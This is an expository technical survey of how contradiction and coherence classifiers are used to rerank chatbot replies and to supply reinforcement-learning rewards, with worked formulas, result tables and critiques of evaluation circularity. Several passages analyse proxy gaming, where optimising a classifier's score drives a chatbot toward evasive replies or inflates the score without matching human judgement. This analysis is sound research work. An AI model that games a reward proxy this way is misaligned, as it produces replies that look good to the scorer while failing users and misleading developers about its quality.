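Welleck and colleagues tested reranking on a chatbot with an assigned persona. This chatbot didn't write its replies but picked them from a set of existing utterances. An NLI model trained on their Dialogue NLI dataset compared each candidate with each sentence of the persona, and a candidate that contradicted one lost points:

new score = s − λ(s₁ − sₖ) × confidence

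Here s is the chatbot's own score for the candidate, s₁ and sₖ are its scores for the first and k-th ranked candidates, and the confidence is the NLI model's confidence in the contradiction. The researchers used λ = 1 and k = 10, so a top candidate that the NLI model flagged with full confidence dropped to tenth place. Unflagged candidates kept their scores. In one example, the persona included "i love country music", and the chatbot's top two candidates were "yes. i do not like country though." and "i hate country music. you?". The NLI model flagged both, and they fell below candidates such as "i really like country. do you have any pets?".

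The researchers built three test sets, about what the character has, likes and is. For each context, the chatbot chose from 31 candidate replies: the real next utterance, ten that agreed with the persona, ten that contradicted it and ten random ones.

| Test set | Contradiction ranked first (%), before → after | Real reply ranked first (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Possessions | 32.5 → 9.0 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
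| Likes | 17.6 → 4.1 | 16.9 → 18.7 |
| Attributes | 8.0 → 5.7 | 35.2 → 36.4 |

The chatbot contradicted its persona less often and picked the real reply slightly more often, so it became more consistent without losing relevance. But the conditions were favourable, because the labels for the contradictory candidates came from the same kind of triples used to produce the NLI model's training data, and nearly a third of the candidates were contradictions.

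Welleck and colleagues also had people hold 100 conversations with each version and mark which of the chatbot's utterances were contradictory and which were consistent with the persona. After a statistical correction for strict and lenient annotators, the share of contradictory utterances fell from 0.25 to 0.16, and the share consistent with the persona rose from 0.27 to 0.35. Without the correction, the changes were about half as large, from 0.23 to 0.19 and from 0.24 to 0.28. The standard deviations on the corrected figures were between 0.06 and 0.08, about as large as the improvements, so the evidence is encouraging but fairly weak.

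In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) used conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition for voice chatbots. They trained four classifiers to predict whether annotators would find a reply comprehensible, on topic, interesting, and a good basis for continuing the conversation. They counted the first two as coherence and the other two as engagement. A small ranking network then used the four outputs for each of 15 beam-search candidates to choose a reply.

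Annotators rated the replies in 250 interactions from 1 to 5. Reranking raised average coherence from 2.34 to 2.42 and average engagement from 1.80 to 2.16. When the researchers also used the classifiers to train the chatbot and then reranked its drafts, coherence averaged 2.55 and engagement 2.31.

Reranking alone improves coherence only slightly, and the design may explain part of this. Yi and colleagues trained the ranking network to prefer candidates with a higher BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference reply. The reference replies were those a competition chatbot had given. The network could use the coherence classifiers only as far as they helped it predict that overlap. The classifiers' outputs also correlated only weakly to moderately (0.2 to 0.4) with people's ratings of individual replies.

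Cui and colleagues reported the largest gain. Having the classifier choose among 20 beam-search candidates at every turn raised their BART chatbot's coherence rate at the tenth turn of self-talk from 21.9% to 86.42%. The rate increased with the number of candidates, and reranking also helped a version of the chatbot that had been trained on its own mistakes. The researchers concluded that the chatbot can produce coherent candidates and that the classifier can identify them.

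That is probably true to some extent, but the same classifier both chose the replies and judged their coherence. If it always picks the highest-scoring candidate, the chosen reply fails only when all 20 candidates fail. The 86.42% is therefore the share of conversations in which the classifier rated at least one of the 20 coherent, correctly or not. The classifier may often mistake incoherent replies for coherent ones. It is a RoBERTa model trained on DECODE that reads the whole history at once, and when Nie and colleagues tested a detector of that design on real human–bot chats, it caught only 50.1% of the contradictions. Cui and colleagues collected human ratings only for the chatbot without reranking.

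The rise also combines two effects. Reranking improves the reply at turn 10, but it has already changed the previous nine replies, and a chatbot with fewer contradictions in its history has an easier task. Users would benefit from both effects, but we can't tell from the figure how much the choice at any one turn contributes.

### From Meena to current systems

Google's chatbot Meena, introduced in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), chose its replies without a classifier. It sampled 20 candidates and sent the most probable one, a method called *sample-and-rank*. Replies chosen from 400 samples made less sense to human raters than those chosen from 20. Adding a filter against repetition raised Meena's average for sensible and specific replies from 74% to 79%.

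Its successor LaMDA added learned scores. As *LaMDA* (2022) describes, crowdworkers labelled the chatbot's replies in 6,400 dialogues as sensible, specific and interesting, and the developers trained the chatbot itself to predict these labels. It first discarded drafts whose predicted safety was below a threshold, then ranked the others by

quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

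A reply counts as sensible if it makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier, so P(sensible) is in effect a coherence score. It has three times the weight of each of the other two terms, which are included because sensibleness alone rewards generic replies. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% for sensibleness, more than some large chatbots of the time.

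For example, suppose a user says "I love Eurovision". With invented probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.05 for specific and 0.05 for interesting, the reply "Me too" would get a quality score of 2.95. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" might get 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, and would be chosen with a score of 3.80.

Research systems still rerank, though coherence is rarely the main criterion. *EmoStance* (2026), which aims at empathetic replies, first predicts the emotional stance the reply should take. It can then sample several drafts and have a classifier check whether each one, read as the next turn in the conversation, takes that stance. In a debt-collection system from *Everyone is unique* (2026), an LLM judge scores a list of drafts for respect and empathy, for transparency, and for feasibility. It scores the list again in reverse order because a draft's position can affect its score. Coherence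 is a criterion in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), where a language model assembles each turn from candidate sentences under instructions that emphasise coherence with the speaker's earlier commitments.

Production systems have used reranking too. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a chatbot with 6 billion parameters that sampled several replies and sent the one that a smaller reward model scored highest. The reward model predicted engagement from signs such as whether the user asked for a different reply. More recent accounts focus on training the chat model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a production chatbot towards a score that predicts "love" reactions, then comparing versions on at least a million prompts each. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar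 live comparisons for every update of its chat models. These accounts may reflect a move from reranking towards training, but companies publish too little about how their products pick a reply to be sure.

### What it costs

To rerank n candidates, the system must generate and score n drafts for every reply. With 20 candidates per turn, the chatbot writes 200 drafts over ten turns, and the user sees ten of them. The wait needn't be 20 times as long, because the chatbot can process the context once and write the drafts in parallel, but most of the extra computing remains. Users also can't watch a reply appear word by word, because the classifier needs complete drafts.

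The amount of computation needed to score replies varies widely. Nie's more reliable detector compares a reply with one earlier utterance at a time, so checking 20 drafts against ten earlier utterances by the chatbot takes 200 comparisons. LaMDA needed only a few extra tokens per score, because the model that judged a draft had already processed the context and the draft while writing it. Comparing drafts with each other can take a lot of computation. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), which covers speech tasks rather than chat, tried several ways of choosing among 17 candidates. Comparing every pair once takes 136 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 16.

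Reranking leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. Every reply it sends is one it could have written without the classifier, and picking the best of n drafts shifts the overall distribution of replies by an amount that grows only slowly with n. The developer can change the threshold or the weight λ without retraining, or draw at random from the better drafts instead of always sending the top one. If the classifier turns out to give higher scores to evasive replies, switching it off immediately restores the original chatbot.

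## How does the classifier's score become a training reward?

Reinforcement learning uses the same frozen classifier to change the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes a reply to a context, the classifier scores the reply, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this over many contexts.

Standard training raises the probability of a reply that a person wrote. Here there is no human reply to copy, only the chatbot's own attempt and a number. The simplest way to learn from these, a *policy gradient* method, changes the parameters in proportion to

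(r − b) × ∇ log p(reply | context)

In the first factor, r is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for replies to that context. This factor sets the size of the step and whether it makes the reply more or less probable. The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the reply more probable. Standard training moves them in the same direction for a human reply.

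In the tomato conversation, the baseline is the five drafts' average classifier score, about 0.52. "Bake a tart, I make one every Sunday" (0.04) gets a factor of −0.48, so training makes it less probable. "Stuff them with rice and herbs" (0.90) gets +0.38, and the evasive "That's interesting, tell me more" (0.99) gets +0.47. The beef recipe (0.60) gets +0.08, so it becomes slightly more probable, although the user is a vegetarian. The score covers the whole reply, so in this simple version the beef recipe's harmless words "Stuff them with" and its mistaken "since you love meat" get the same factor.

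### From language-model probabilities to trained classifiers

Early coherence rewards didn't need a classifier. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, used two language models trained on film subtitles. One estimates the probability of a reply given the previous two turns. The other works backwards and estimates the probability of the previous utterance given the reply:

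coherence reward = (1/Nₐ) log p(a | context) + (1/N_q) log p_back(q | a)

Here a is the reply, q is the utterance it answers, and Nₐ and N_q are their lengths in tokens. The backward term lowers the reward for stock phrases. Almost anything could come before "I don't know", so the backward model gives any particular utterance a low probability. "I'm 16, why are you asking?" strongly suggests that the other speaker asked about age, so a question about age gets a higher probability.

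This score made up half the total reward. A quarter rewarded replies that were unlikely to prompt a stock answer, and a quarter rewarded turns that differed from the same speaker's previous turn. Two copies of the chatbot talked to each other for up to five turns, and the algorithm credited each reply with the total reward of the conversation, so a reply could earn reward for the later turns it led to.

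Human judges compared this chatbot with one that reranked beam-search candidates using much the same forward and backward probabilities. The reward-trained chatbot won 40% of comparisons and lost 36% on single replies, but won 72% and lost 12% on simulated five-turn conversations. This suggests that the benefit was mostly in how conversations developed. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training rather than reranking, because the reward-trained chatbot also had the other two rewards.

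The chatbot also got stuck in loops. In one, the speakers kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The reward for novelty didn't prevent this because each speaker's consecutive turns were different. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a hand-designed reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the reward would come from people.

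Two papers from 2018 added trained models to the reward. In *Scalable Sentiment for Sequence-to-sequence Chatbot Response with Performance Analysis*, the reward combined the log-probability of the reply, a sentiment score, and a score from 0 to 1 for whether two utterances made a good pair. A separately trained network produced the pair score.

*Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2018) compared several coherence rewards for single replies. Two came from matching models that had learned to rank a real reply above five random ones. A GRU model condenses the message and the reply into a vector each before comparing them, and MatchPyramid compares them word by word. A third reward was the similarity between the average word vectors of the message and the reply. Two more used backward probability, one from a fixed model and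 one from a model that learned together with the chatbot. Annotators graded the replies from 1 to 5.

| Reward | Average grade, Weibo posts | Average grade, film subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Word-vector similarity | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| Matching model, GRU | 3.21 | 3.11 |
| Matching model, MatchPyramid | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| Backward probability, fixed model | 3.20 | 3.12 |
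| Backward probability, trained jointly | 3.30 | 3.20 |

All the rewards helped, but the trained matchers did no better than the older backward probability. Like other models trained on random replies, they mostly checked the topic. When the message was about a wonderful dunk by the basketball player Wade, the chatbot trained with MatchPyramid replied "Wade, Wade, Wade".

The reward model can also change during training. Khandelwal had the chatbot converse with a simulated user and sorted its replies into three reward categories by their scores from the quality modules. Khandelwal then trained a reward estimator to rate the upper categories above the lowest, and alternated between updating the chatbot and updating the estimator.

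In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) kept their coherence classifier frozen and also collected human ratings. Their chatbot teaches a user about a passage the user can't see. They trained the classifier on conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, labelling the real next reply as coherent and all later replies in the same conversation as incoherent. The incoherent examples share the conversation's topic, so the classifier has to learn more than topic matching.

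The chatbot then practised with a frozen student model. At each turn it wrote one reply by sampling and another by always taking the most probable next token. The sampled reply's reward was r and the other reply's was b, so training made a sampled reply more probable only if it earned the higher reward. The researchers trained one version with the coherence score as its only reward and another with an additional reward for covering the content of the passage. In the human test, 24 people talked to the chatbots about 16 passages from each source.

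| Passages | Training reward | Classifier score (0–1) | Human coherence (1–3) | Human readability (1–3) | Human overall (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 0.503 | 2.07 | 2.79 | 1.84 |
| | Coherence | 0.807 | 2.42 | 2.81 | 2.34 |
| | Coherence and coverage | 0.617 | 2.26 | 2.88 | 2.37 |
| News | None | 0.521 | 2.28 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| | Coherence | 0.845 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 1.93 |
| | Coherence and coverage | 0.604 | 2.57 | 2.71 | 2.53 |
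| Paper abstracts | None | 0.565 | 1.58 | 2.55 | 1.40 |
| | Coherence | 0.806 | 1.82 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| | Coherence and coverage | 0.766 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 2.09 |

Training on coherence alone raised both the classifier's score and people's coherence ratings for all three kinds of passage, which is good evidence that such a reward can work. But readability fell for news and abstracts, and overall quality fell for abstracts. For news and abstracts, people also rated the chatbot trained on the combined reward as more coherent than the one trained on coherence alone, even though the classifier scored it lower. Cai and colleagues attribute this to replies that moved too far from the passage. Asked what Concorde was famous for, the chatbot trained on coherence alone answered "the speed of sound at Mach 2.04", which addresses the question but misstates the fact. With so few passages of each kind, the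 smaller differences are uncertain.

### Staying close to the original chatbot

A classifier that has learned to detect incoherence may give a high score to broken English, so training on its score alone can make a chatbot less fluent. Cai and colleagues countered this by continuing standard training on human conversations alongside reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the *reference model*, which is the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning:

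reward = f(U, y) − β × KL

KL = Σₜ log [p(yₜ | U, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ÷ p₀(yₜ | U, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

U is the context, y is the reply, f is the classifier's score, p is the policy in training and p₀ is the reference model. For a single reply, the sum is the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply is under p than under p₀. Its average over the policy's replies is the *KL divergence* from the reference model, in units called nats. The weight β was 0.2. To save computation, the researchers limited replies to 20 tokens when calculating the KL term.

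Suppose the classifier gives a reply 0.98, but the policy makes it about 20 times as probable as the reference model did. The KL term is 3, so the reward is 0.98 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.38. Another reply scores only 0.90 but is 1.65 times as probable as it was under the reference model, for a KL term of 0.5. Its reward is 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80. The second reply gets the larger reward because the first scores only 0.08 higher but loses 0.5 more for departing from the reference model.

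Cui and colleagues optimised this reward with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy gradient method that takes small steps. In each round, the algorithm collects a batch of replies and improves the policy on them, but it gives no credit for pushing a token's probability beyond a set range, often 20% above or below its value when the batch began. This restricts how much the policy changes in one round, while the KL term penalises its total distance from the reference model, regardless of the number of rounds.

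### The ideal policy

We can work out which policy would earn the highest possible reward. For a fixed context, the average reward of a policy p is

J(p) = Σ p(y) f(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) ÷ p₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible replies y. Now define a new policy by multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(f/β) and dividing by their total, so that they again add up to 1:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(f(y)/β) ÷ Z, with Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(f(y)/β)

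Taking logarithms and rearranging gives f(y) = β log [p*(y) ÷ p₀(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute this into J, the reference probabilities cancel, and

J(p) = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) ÷ p*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical, so the best policy is p*. Real training only approaches it, because PPO learns from a limited number of sampled replies and a neural network can't adjust every reply independently.

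The formula also limits how much the classifier can change. For two replies a and b,

p*(a) ÷ p*(b) = [p₀(a) ÷ p₀(b)] × exp[(f(a) − f(b)) ÷ β]

If the score is a probability between 0 and 1, two scores differ by at most 1. With β = 0.2, the odds between two replies can then shift by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. If the original chatbot was 1,000 times as likely to produce a contradiction as a sensible reply, the ideal policy would still be nearly 7 times as likely to produce the contradiction. Halving β to 0.1 would raise the limit to about 22,000.

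A reward has no such limit if it is a *logit*. The classifier computes a logit, which can be any number, for each label, and a function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Cui and colleagues write that their reward is the logit for the coherent label, but they also describe the coherence score as the output of a softmax. They also mention a clipped reward, and clipping a logit would limit it to the allowed range.

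The choice between the two kinds of reward matters a good deal. The table applies both to the drafts from the tomato conversation, as if these were the only possible replies. It assumes that the classifier's logits for its two labels are equal and opposite, so the logit for "coherent" is half that label's log-odds.

| Draft | Classifier probability | Original chatbot (%) | Ideal policy, probability as reward (%) | Ideal policy, logit as reward (%) |
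|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bake a tart, I make one every Sunday" | 0.04 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 0.001 |
| "Try a tart, I bake one most Sundays" | 0.05 | 34.7 | 14.5 | 0.001 |
| "Stuff them with beef, since you love meat" | 0.60 | 7.7 | 50.6 | 1.1 |
| "Stuff them with rice and herbs" | 0.90 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 4.7 |
| "That's interesting, tell me more" | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 94.2 |

With the probability as the reward, the two tarts fall from 92% of replies to 37%, and the only good reply rises from 0.4% to 11%. The beef recipe does best, because the original chatbot was already likely to give it and its detector score is passable. With the logit as the reward, the contradictions about baking almost disappear, but the chatbot almost always gives the evasive reply. Logits exaggerate small differences between replies whose probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. Under the same assumption, raising the classifier's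 probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 would multiply the odds by about 317, more than raising it from 0 to 1 would when the probability is the reward. The KL penalty is the same in both cases, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the score.

Cui and colleagues plot the coherence rate of their chatbots over ten turns of self-talk. The rate stays higher for the chatbot trained with reinforcement learning than for the one with only standard training. This is weak evidence that the conversations improved, because the classifier that supplied the reward also counted the coherent replies, a problem shared with reranking, and nobody rated the reinforcement-trained chatbot's conversations.

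### Rewarding consistency turn by turn

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* applies the same loop to a more recent model, with an LLM judge in place of a trained classifier, to build simulated people for training and testing other AI systems. One model plays a patient, a student or a chat partner with a written persona, and a second model plays the therapist, the teacher or the other partner. Simulated patients with depression tended to act cured after a few turns, and simulated students gave up their preferred way of learning when a teacher suggested an easier one.

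The researchers defined three measures, all of which rely on Llama-3.1-70B as the judge:

- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit the persona. The judge sees the persona and a single line, without the rest of the conversation.
- *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that don't conflict with any earlier line by the same speaker. A single conflict is enough for a line to fail.
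- *Q&A consistency* tests whether the model still answers questions as its persona would. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the persona, the model answers them as the conversation goes on, and the judge compares its answers with the right ones.

Line-to-line consistency, which seems closest to what a contradiction detector measures, can be high even when a speaker keeps repeating the same mistake. In one sample conversation, Deborah, whose persona lives in West Virginia, starts repeating her partner's line about the lovely parks around Duluth. Each repetition conflicts with her persona but agrees with the one before. As conversations grew longer, two of the three models tested became less consistent with their personas but more consistent with their own earlier lines. The researchers chose prompt-to-line consistency as the training reward, partly because it agreed with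 human judgement and needed less computation.

They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 39,000 lines of generated dialogue in the standard way, then continued with PPO. The model generated whole conversations and received a reward between 0 and 1 for each of its lines. For comparison, they tested KTO, which learns from a fixed set of lines labelled desirable or undesirable. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency in new conversations of 10 to 60 lines.

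| Task | Original model | Standard training | KTO | PPO | Gain of PPO over original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5 |
| Education | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6 |
| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for almost none of the improvement in open conversation, because standard training alone had already reached 0.980. It made a large difference for simulated students and patients, where standard training either didn't help or lowered the scores. The improvement also lasted in long conversations. At 60 lines, the simulated patient trained with PPO scored 0.877, against 0.571 for the original model.

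As with Cui's chatbot, the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result, and some of its verdicts were plainly wrong. In the education task, the judge explains its reasoning, then answers YES if the line contradicts the persona. In two sample conversations, it answered YES for four lines after explaining that each one fitted the student's learning style. The scores for these conversations, 0.4 and 0.8 over five lines each, match counting all four lines as contradictions. Some of the rise from 0.824 to 0.994 may therefore come from lines that trigger this mistake less often, rather than from a more consistent student.

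In a small human check, 30 annotators answered 75 questions about the consistency of individual lines, and only 30 of the questions used output from the trained models. The researchers write that human evaluation supports the improvements, but they give no separate human scores for dialogue before and after training. They do report how well the judge agrees with people, but the October 2025 version gives two sets of figures. The text puts agreement between the judge and people at 76.73% and agreement among people at 69.16%, while the tables have 80.03% and 72.91%. The two sets differ more on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The text gives 0.400 for the judge and 0.063 for people, and the tables give 0.552 and 0.303. In both sets, the judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other, but the level of agreement is unclear.

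Two further checks tested for side effects. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, the trained model won 21.84% of comparisons and the original 22.92%, so training did little harm there. In the second check, GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations per task on broader qualities. It gave the trained models 96% for coherence in open conversation and 90% in education, but only 50% in mental health. There are no ratings from before training, so PPO may not have caused the low score. But a simulated patient can stay true to its persona in nine lines out of ten and still respond poorly to the therapist. The reward couldn't detect this because the judge's input left out the therapist's lines.

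The researchers also warn that their reward treats identity as fixed and may penalise justified changes of mind. A patient who slowly learns to accept praise over 60 lines of good therapy would lose reward for each line that no longer fitted the persona, just as a patient cured in a single turn would. A contradiction detector has the same problem when a chatbot corrects an earlier mistake. "Sorry, I was wrong, tomatoes are a fruit" is the right thing to say, but it conflicts with what the chatbot said before.

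### What training does that reranking doesn't

Training can produce good replies that a reranker would almost never find among its drafts. Suppose the original chatbot gives a good reply a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a reranker samples 20 drafts, the chance that the reply is among them is at most 1 in 500. With a score between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, the ideal policy could raise the reply's probability to as much as 1 in 67 for each draft. A smaller β would allow a larger increase. In practice, the chatbot has to produce a good reply occasionally during training so that the classifier can reward it.

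Training adjusts parameters that affect every reply, so what the chatbot learns in one conversation, good or bad, can carry over to others. For example, if the classifier wrongly penalises blunt replies about food, the chatbot may become less direct on other topics too.

Training can also take later turns into account. A reranker picks the highest-scoring draft, even when a slightly lower-scoring question would have led to a better conversation. Li and colleagues counted the reward from later turns towards earlier replies, and their chatbot learned to end more of its turns with a question. The reward that Cui and colleagues used covers only the reply itself.

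Training the persona models with PPO took about ten hours per task and needed at least three high-end graphics processors, two of them just to run the judge. Training also makes the classifier's preferences part of the chatbot's weights, so a developer who discovers a fault in the classifier has to return to an earlier copy of the chatbot or train it again, rather than just switching the classifier off.

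## Does a higher score mean a more coherent conversation?

Choosing replies by a classifier's score raises that score even when the classifier is poor, so a higher score is weak evidence that the replies got better, and someone has to read them to find out. In their reranking experiment with BlenderBot, Nie and colleagues asked three people to check for contradictions in replies produced with and without reranking by the detector.

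| How the chatbot wrote its drafts | Replies the detector flagged (%), before → after reranking | Replies people called contradictory (%), before → after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1 → 22.7 | 38.3 → 32.0 |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0 → 1.1 | 31.8 → 25.6 |

After reranking, people found about 6 percentage points fewer contradictions with both beam search and top-k sampling. But the detector's own count fell by 15.4 points with beam search and by nearly twice as much, 27.9 points, with sampling. The *proxy–true gap*, the amount by which a proxy score improves more than true quality, was therefore 9.1 points for beam search and 21.7 points for sampling.

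Quality rose here, though by much less than the score, so this isn't *over-optimisation*, which means optimising a proxy score past the point where true quality starts to fall. However, people judged only contradictions, so the experiment couldn't detect a shift towards vaguer replies.

The six-point difference is also imprecise. Half the contexts had previously led to a contradiction, and the logs contained only 381 confirmed contradictions across all the chatbots, so there were probably no more than about 760 contexts. Even with 760, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points if we treat the two sets of replies as independent.

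Before reranking, the detector flagged 29.0% of the sampled replies as contradictory, and human judges flagged 31.8%. These similar totals do not show that the detector was accurate, since it could have flagged the wrong replies. With the recall of 74.3% and false-alarm rate of about 10.5% from Nie's earlier test, it would flag 0.743 × 31.8% + 0.105 × 68.2% ≈ 30.8% of the replies, close to the actual 29.0%, because the false alarms nearly offset the missed contradictions. Reranking removes most of the flagged replies, whether or not they are contradictory, but the missed contradictions remain.

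### Why so many contradictions remained

The same recall gives an estimate of how many contradictions should have remained. For the replies from top-k sampling without reranking:

- People called 31.8% contradictory. The detector would miss 25.7% of those, or 8.2% of all replies.
- The detector left 71.0% of replies unflagged.
- So about 8.2 ÷ 71.0 ≈ 11.5% of the unflagged replies would be contradictory.

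After reranking, the classifier left 98.9% of replies unflagged. If these had contained contradictions as often as unflagged replies did before reranking, people would have found contradictions in about 12% of all replies, but they found more than twice that many.

This estimate assumes that errors are independent, so an unflagged draft is equally likely to be contradictory in any context. But missed contradictions probably cluster in difficult contexts. Suppose 60% of drafts are contradictory in half the contexts and 4% in the other half, for an average of 32%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 30% of unflagged drafts would be contradictory in the difficult contexts and about 1% in the easy ones. Because the reranker has to send a reply in every context, nearly 16% of its replies would be contradictory.

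In the extreme case, all twenty drafts are contradictions. If the detector misses each one with a probability of 25.7%, there is a 99.7% chance that it will miss at least one, and the reranker will send one it missed. The detector would then flag almost none of the replies sent, even though all of them would be contradictions.

Sato and colleagues asked the 3-billion-parameter Blender yes-or-no questions and found that its contradiction rate varied with context. With nucleus sampling, 24.5% of its answers were contradictory when the consistent answer was yes, and 54.1% when it was no.

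The borrowed recall may also be too high. It was measured on contradictions that all three verifiers had agreed on, in conversations with many different chatbots, and less obvious contradictions are probably harder to detect. A recall of about 44% would explain the human result without any clustering. Since the detector flagged 29.0% of replies, its accuracy on a balanced test would then be about 61%. Sato and colleagues later collected chatbot contradictions and measured an accuracy of 61.5% for a detector trained on DECODE when they tested it on replies from a BlenderBot model of about the same size.

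The match may be a coincidence, because Sato's team tested atypical replies. For each context, they generated 100 drafts and kept the one that Nie's detector rated most likely to be contradictory. The test replies therefore all came from the suspicious end of the range, where a similar detector would have trouble telling them apart. Clustering and a lower recall probably both contributed to the result, but the published figures don't show how much each did.

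### One classifier in three roles

Cui and colleagues used the same classifier to reward the chatbot, rerank its drafts and calculate its coherence rate. The large gain they report from reranking is therefore comparable to the fall in flagged replies in Nie's experiment.

Cui's classifier was probably easier to fool than Nie's best detector, because it read the whole history at once. In Nie's natural human–bot conversations, a detector of this design had an AUC of 73.4%, compared with 87.2% for the one that compared utterances one at a time. Cui's classifier did reach 94.24% accuracy on DECODE's development data, but the contradictions in that data were written by people.

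People rated only the original chatbot and the version trained on its own mistakes, and they agreed with the classifier that the second was more coherent. This comparison isn't circular, because the classifier played no part in writing or choosing those replies. The reranked and reinforcement-trained chatbots had no human ratings, and the paper's measure of repetition doesn't cover them either. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, a more recent paper, has a milder version of this problem, since it included human evaluation of only ten dialogues from its trained models.

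### Correlations from before optimisation

Cui and colleagues support their use of the classifier with a correlation of 0.78 between its coherence rates and those of human annotators. Nie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between their detector's average scores and the contradiction rates that people found. Both correlations are high, since 1 would be perfect, but both come from replies produced without using the classifiers for selection or training.

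Nie's correlation also compares whole chatbots, each with at least 180 utterances. It shows that the detector can distinguish a chatbot that often contradicts itself from one that rarely does. Averaging over so many utterances cancels out many individual errors. A reranker can't benefit from this because it compares only a few drafts for the same context. Cui's correlation is between rates, so it probably benefits from averaging too.

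*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested an LLM judge of general reply quality, not a coherence classifier, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all replies, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Some prompts get better replies than others, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help the judge choose among replies to one prompt.

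When the judge chose among four replies, it achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. One problem was that it gave tied scores to 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two replies per prompt, comparing the replies directly achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, while scoring each one separately achieved 21.1%.

Optimisation can also weaken the correlation itself. After reranking with top-k sampling, Nie's detector flagged 1.1% of replies, while people called 25.6% contradictory. Even if every flagged reply was a real contradiction, the correlation between flags and human judgements couldn't be above 0.18. Assuming the borrowed recall, it would have been about 0.68 before reranking. The correlation is lower with the same detector because reranking removed most of the contradictions it could recognise.

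Sato's collection instead contains BlenderBot replies selected for high contradiction scores. Nie's detector picked the reply it scored as most contradictory from each set of 100. At least two of three annotators judged 1,667 of the selected replies contradictory, while all three judged 1,665 consistent. The annotators checked each reply against only one earlier utterance, and the highest score among 100 drafts can still be fairly low. Even so, an extreme score was a poor predictor of the annotators' judgements.

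Training can have a similar effect. For two of the three kinds of passage in Cai and colleagues' experiment, the classifier and the human raters disagreed about which chatbot was most coherent.

### Measuring with a different evaluator

One remedy is to optimise with one classifier and measure with another. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) used a contradiction classifier, described as independently trained, to evaluate a reranker for a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. Reranking raised the pass rate from 77.0% to 87.0%. But the evaluator and the reranker had the same architecture and both learned from DECODE, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

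The replies' word overlap with human replies stayed at 0.171, which is mildly reassuring about their quality. But the researchers measured the overlap on different conversations from those they used to test for contradictions, and the paper has no human ratings of contradiction.

Machine translation has better evidence on this problem, because its researchers routinely compare several metrics with human ratings. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, used different metrics to choose among 20 candidate translations. The table shows their results for English-to-Chinese translation. COMET and BLEURT are trained metrics, while BLEU counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one.

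| Metric that chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard translation) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

COMET and BLEURT scores each improved only when that same metric was used to choose the translations. In the other language pairs, both metrics usually gave higher scores to both selections, but this may reflect shared bias, since they have similar designs and training data. The researchers found that choosing with one trained metric also inflates the scores of related ones, and a comparison with human ratings showed similar distortions. In a public translation competition, a system that used COMET to choose its output ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

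Replacing COMET with another trained metric didn't help much. COMET scored 0.828 for how well its ranking of this system against its rivals matched the human ranking, and two other trained metrics scored 0.820 and 0.822. An overlap metric, chrF, scored only 0.596, so an evaluator that differs from the optimised one can be worse.

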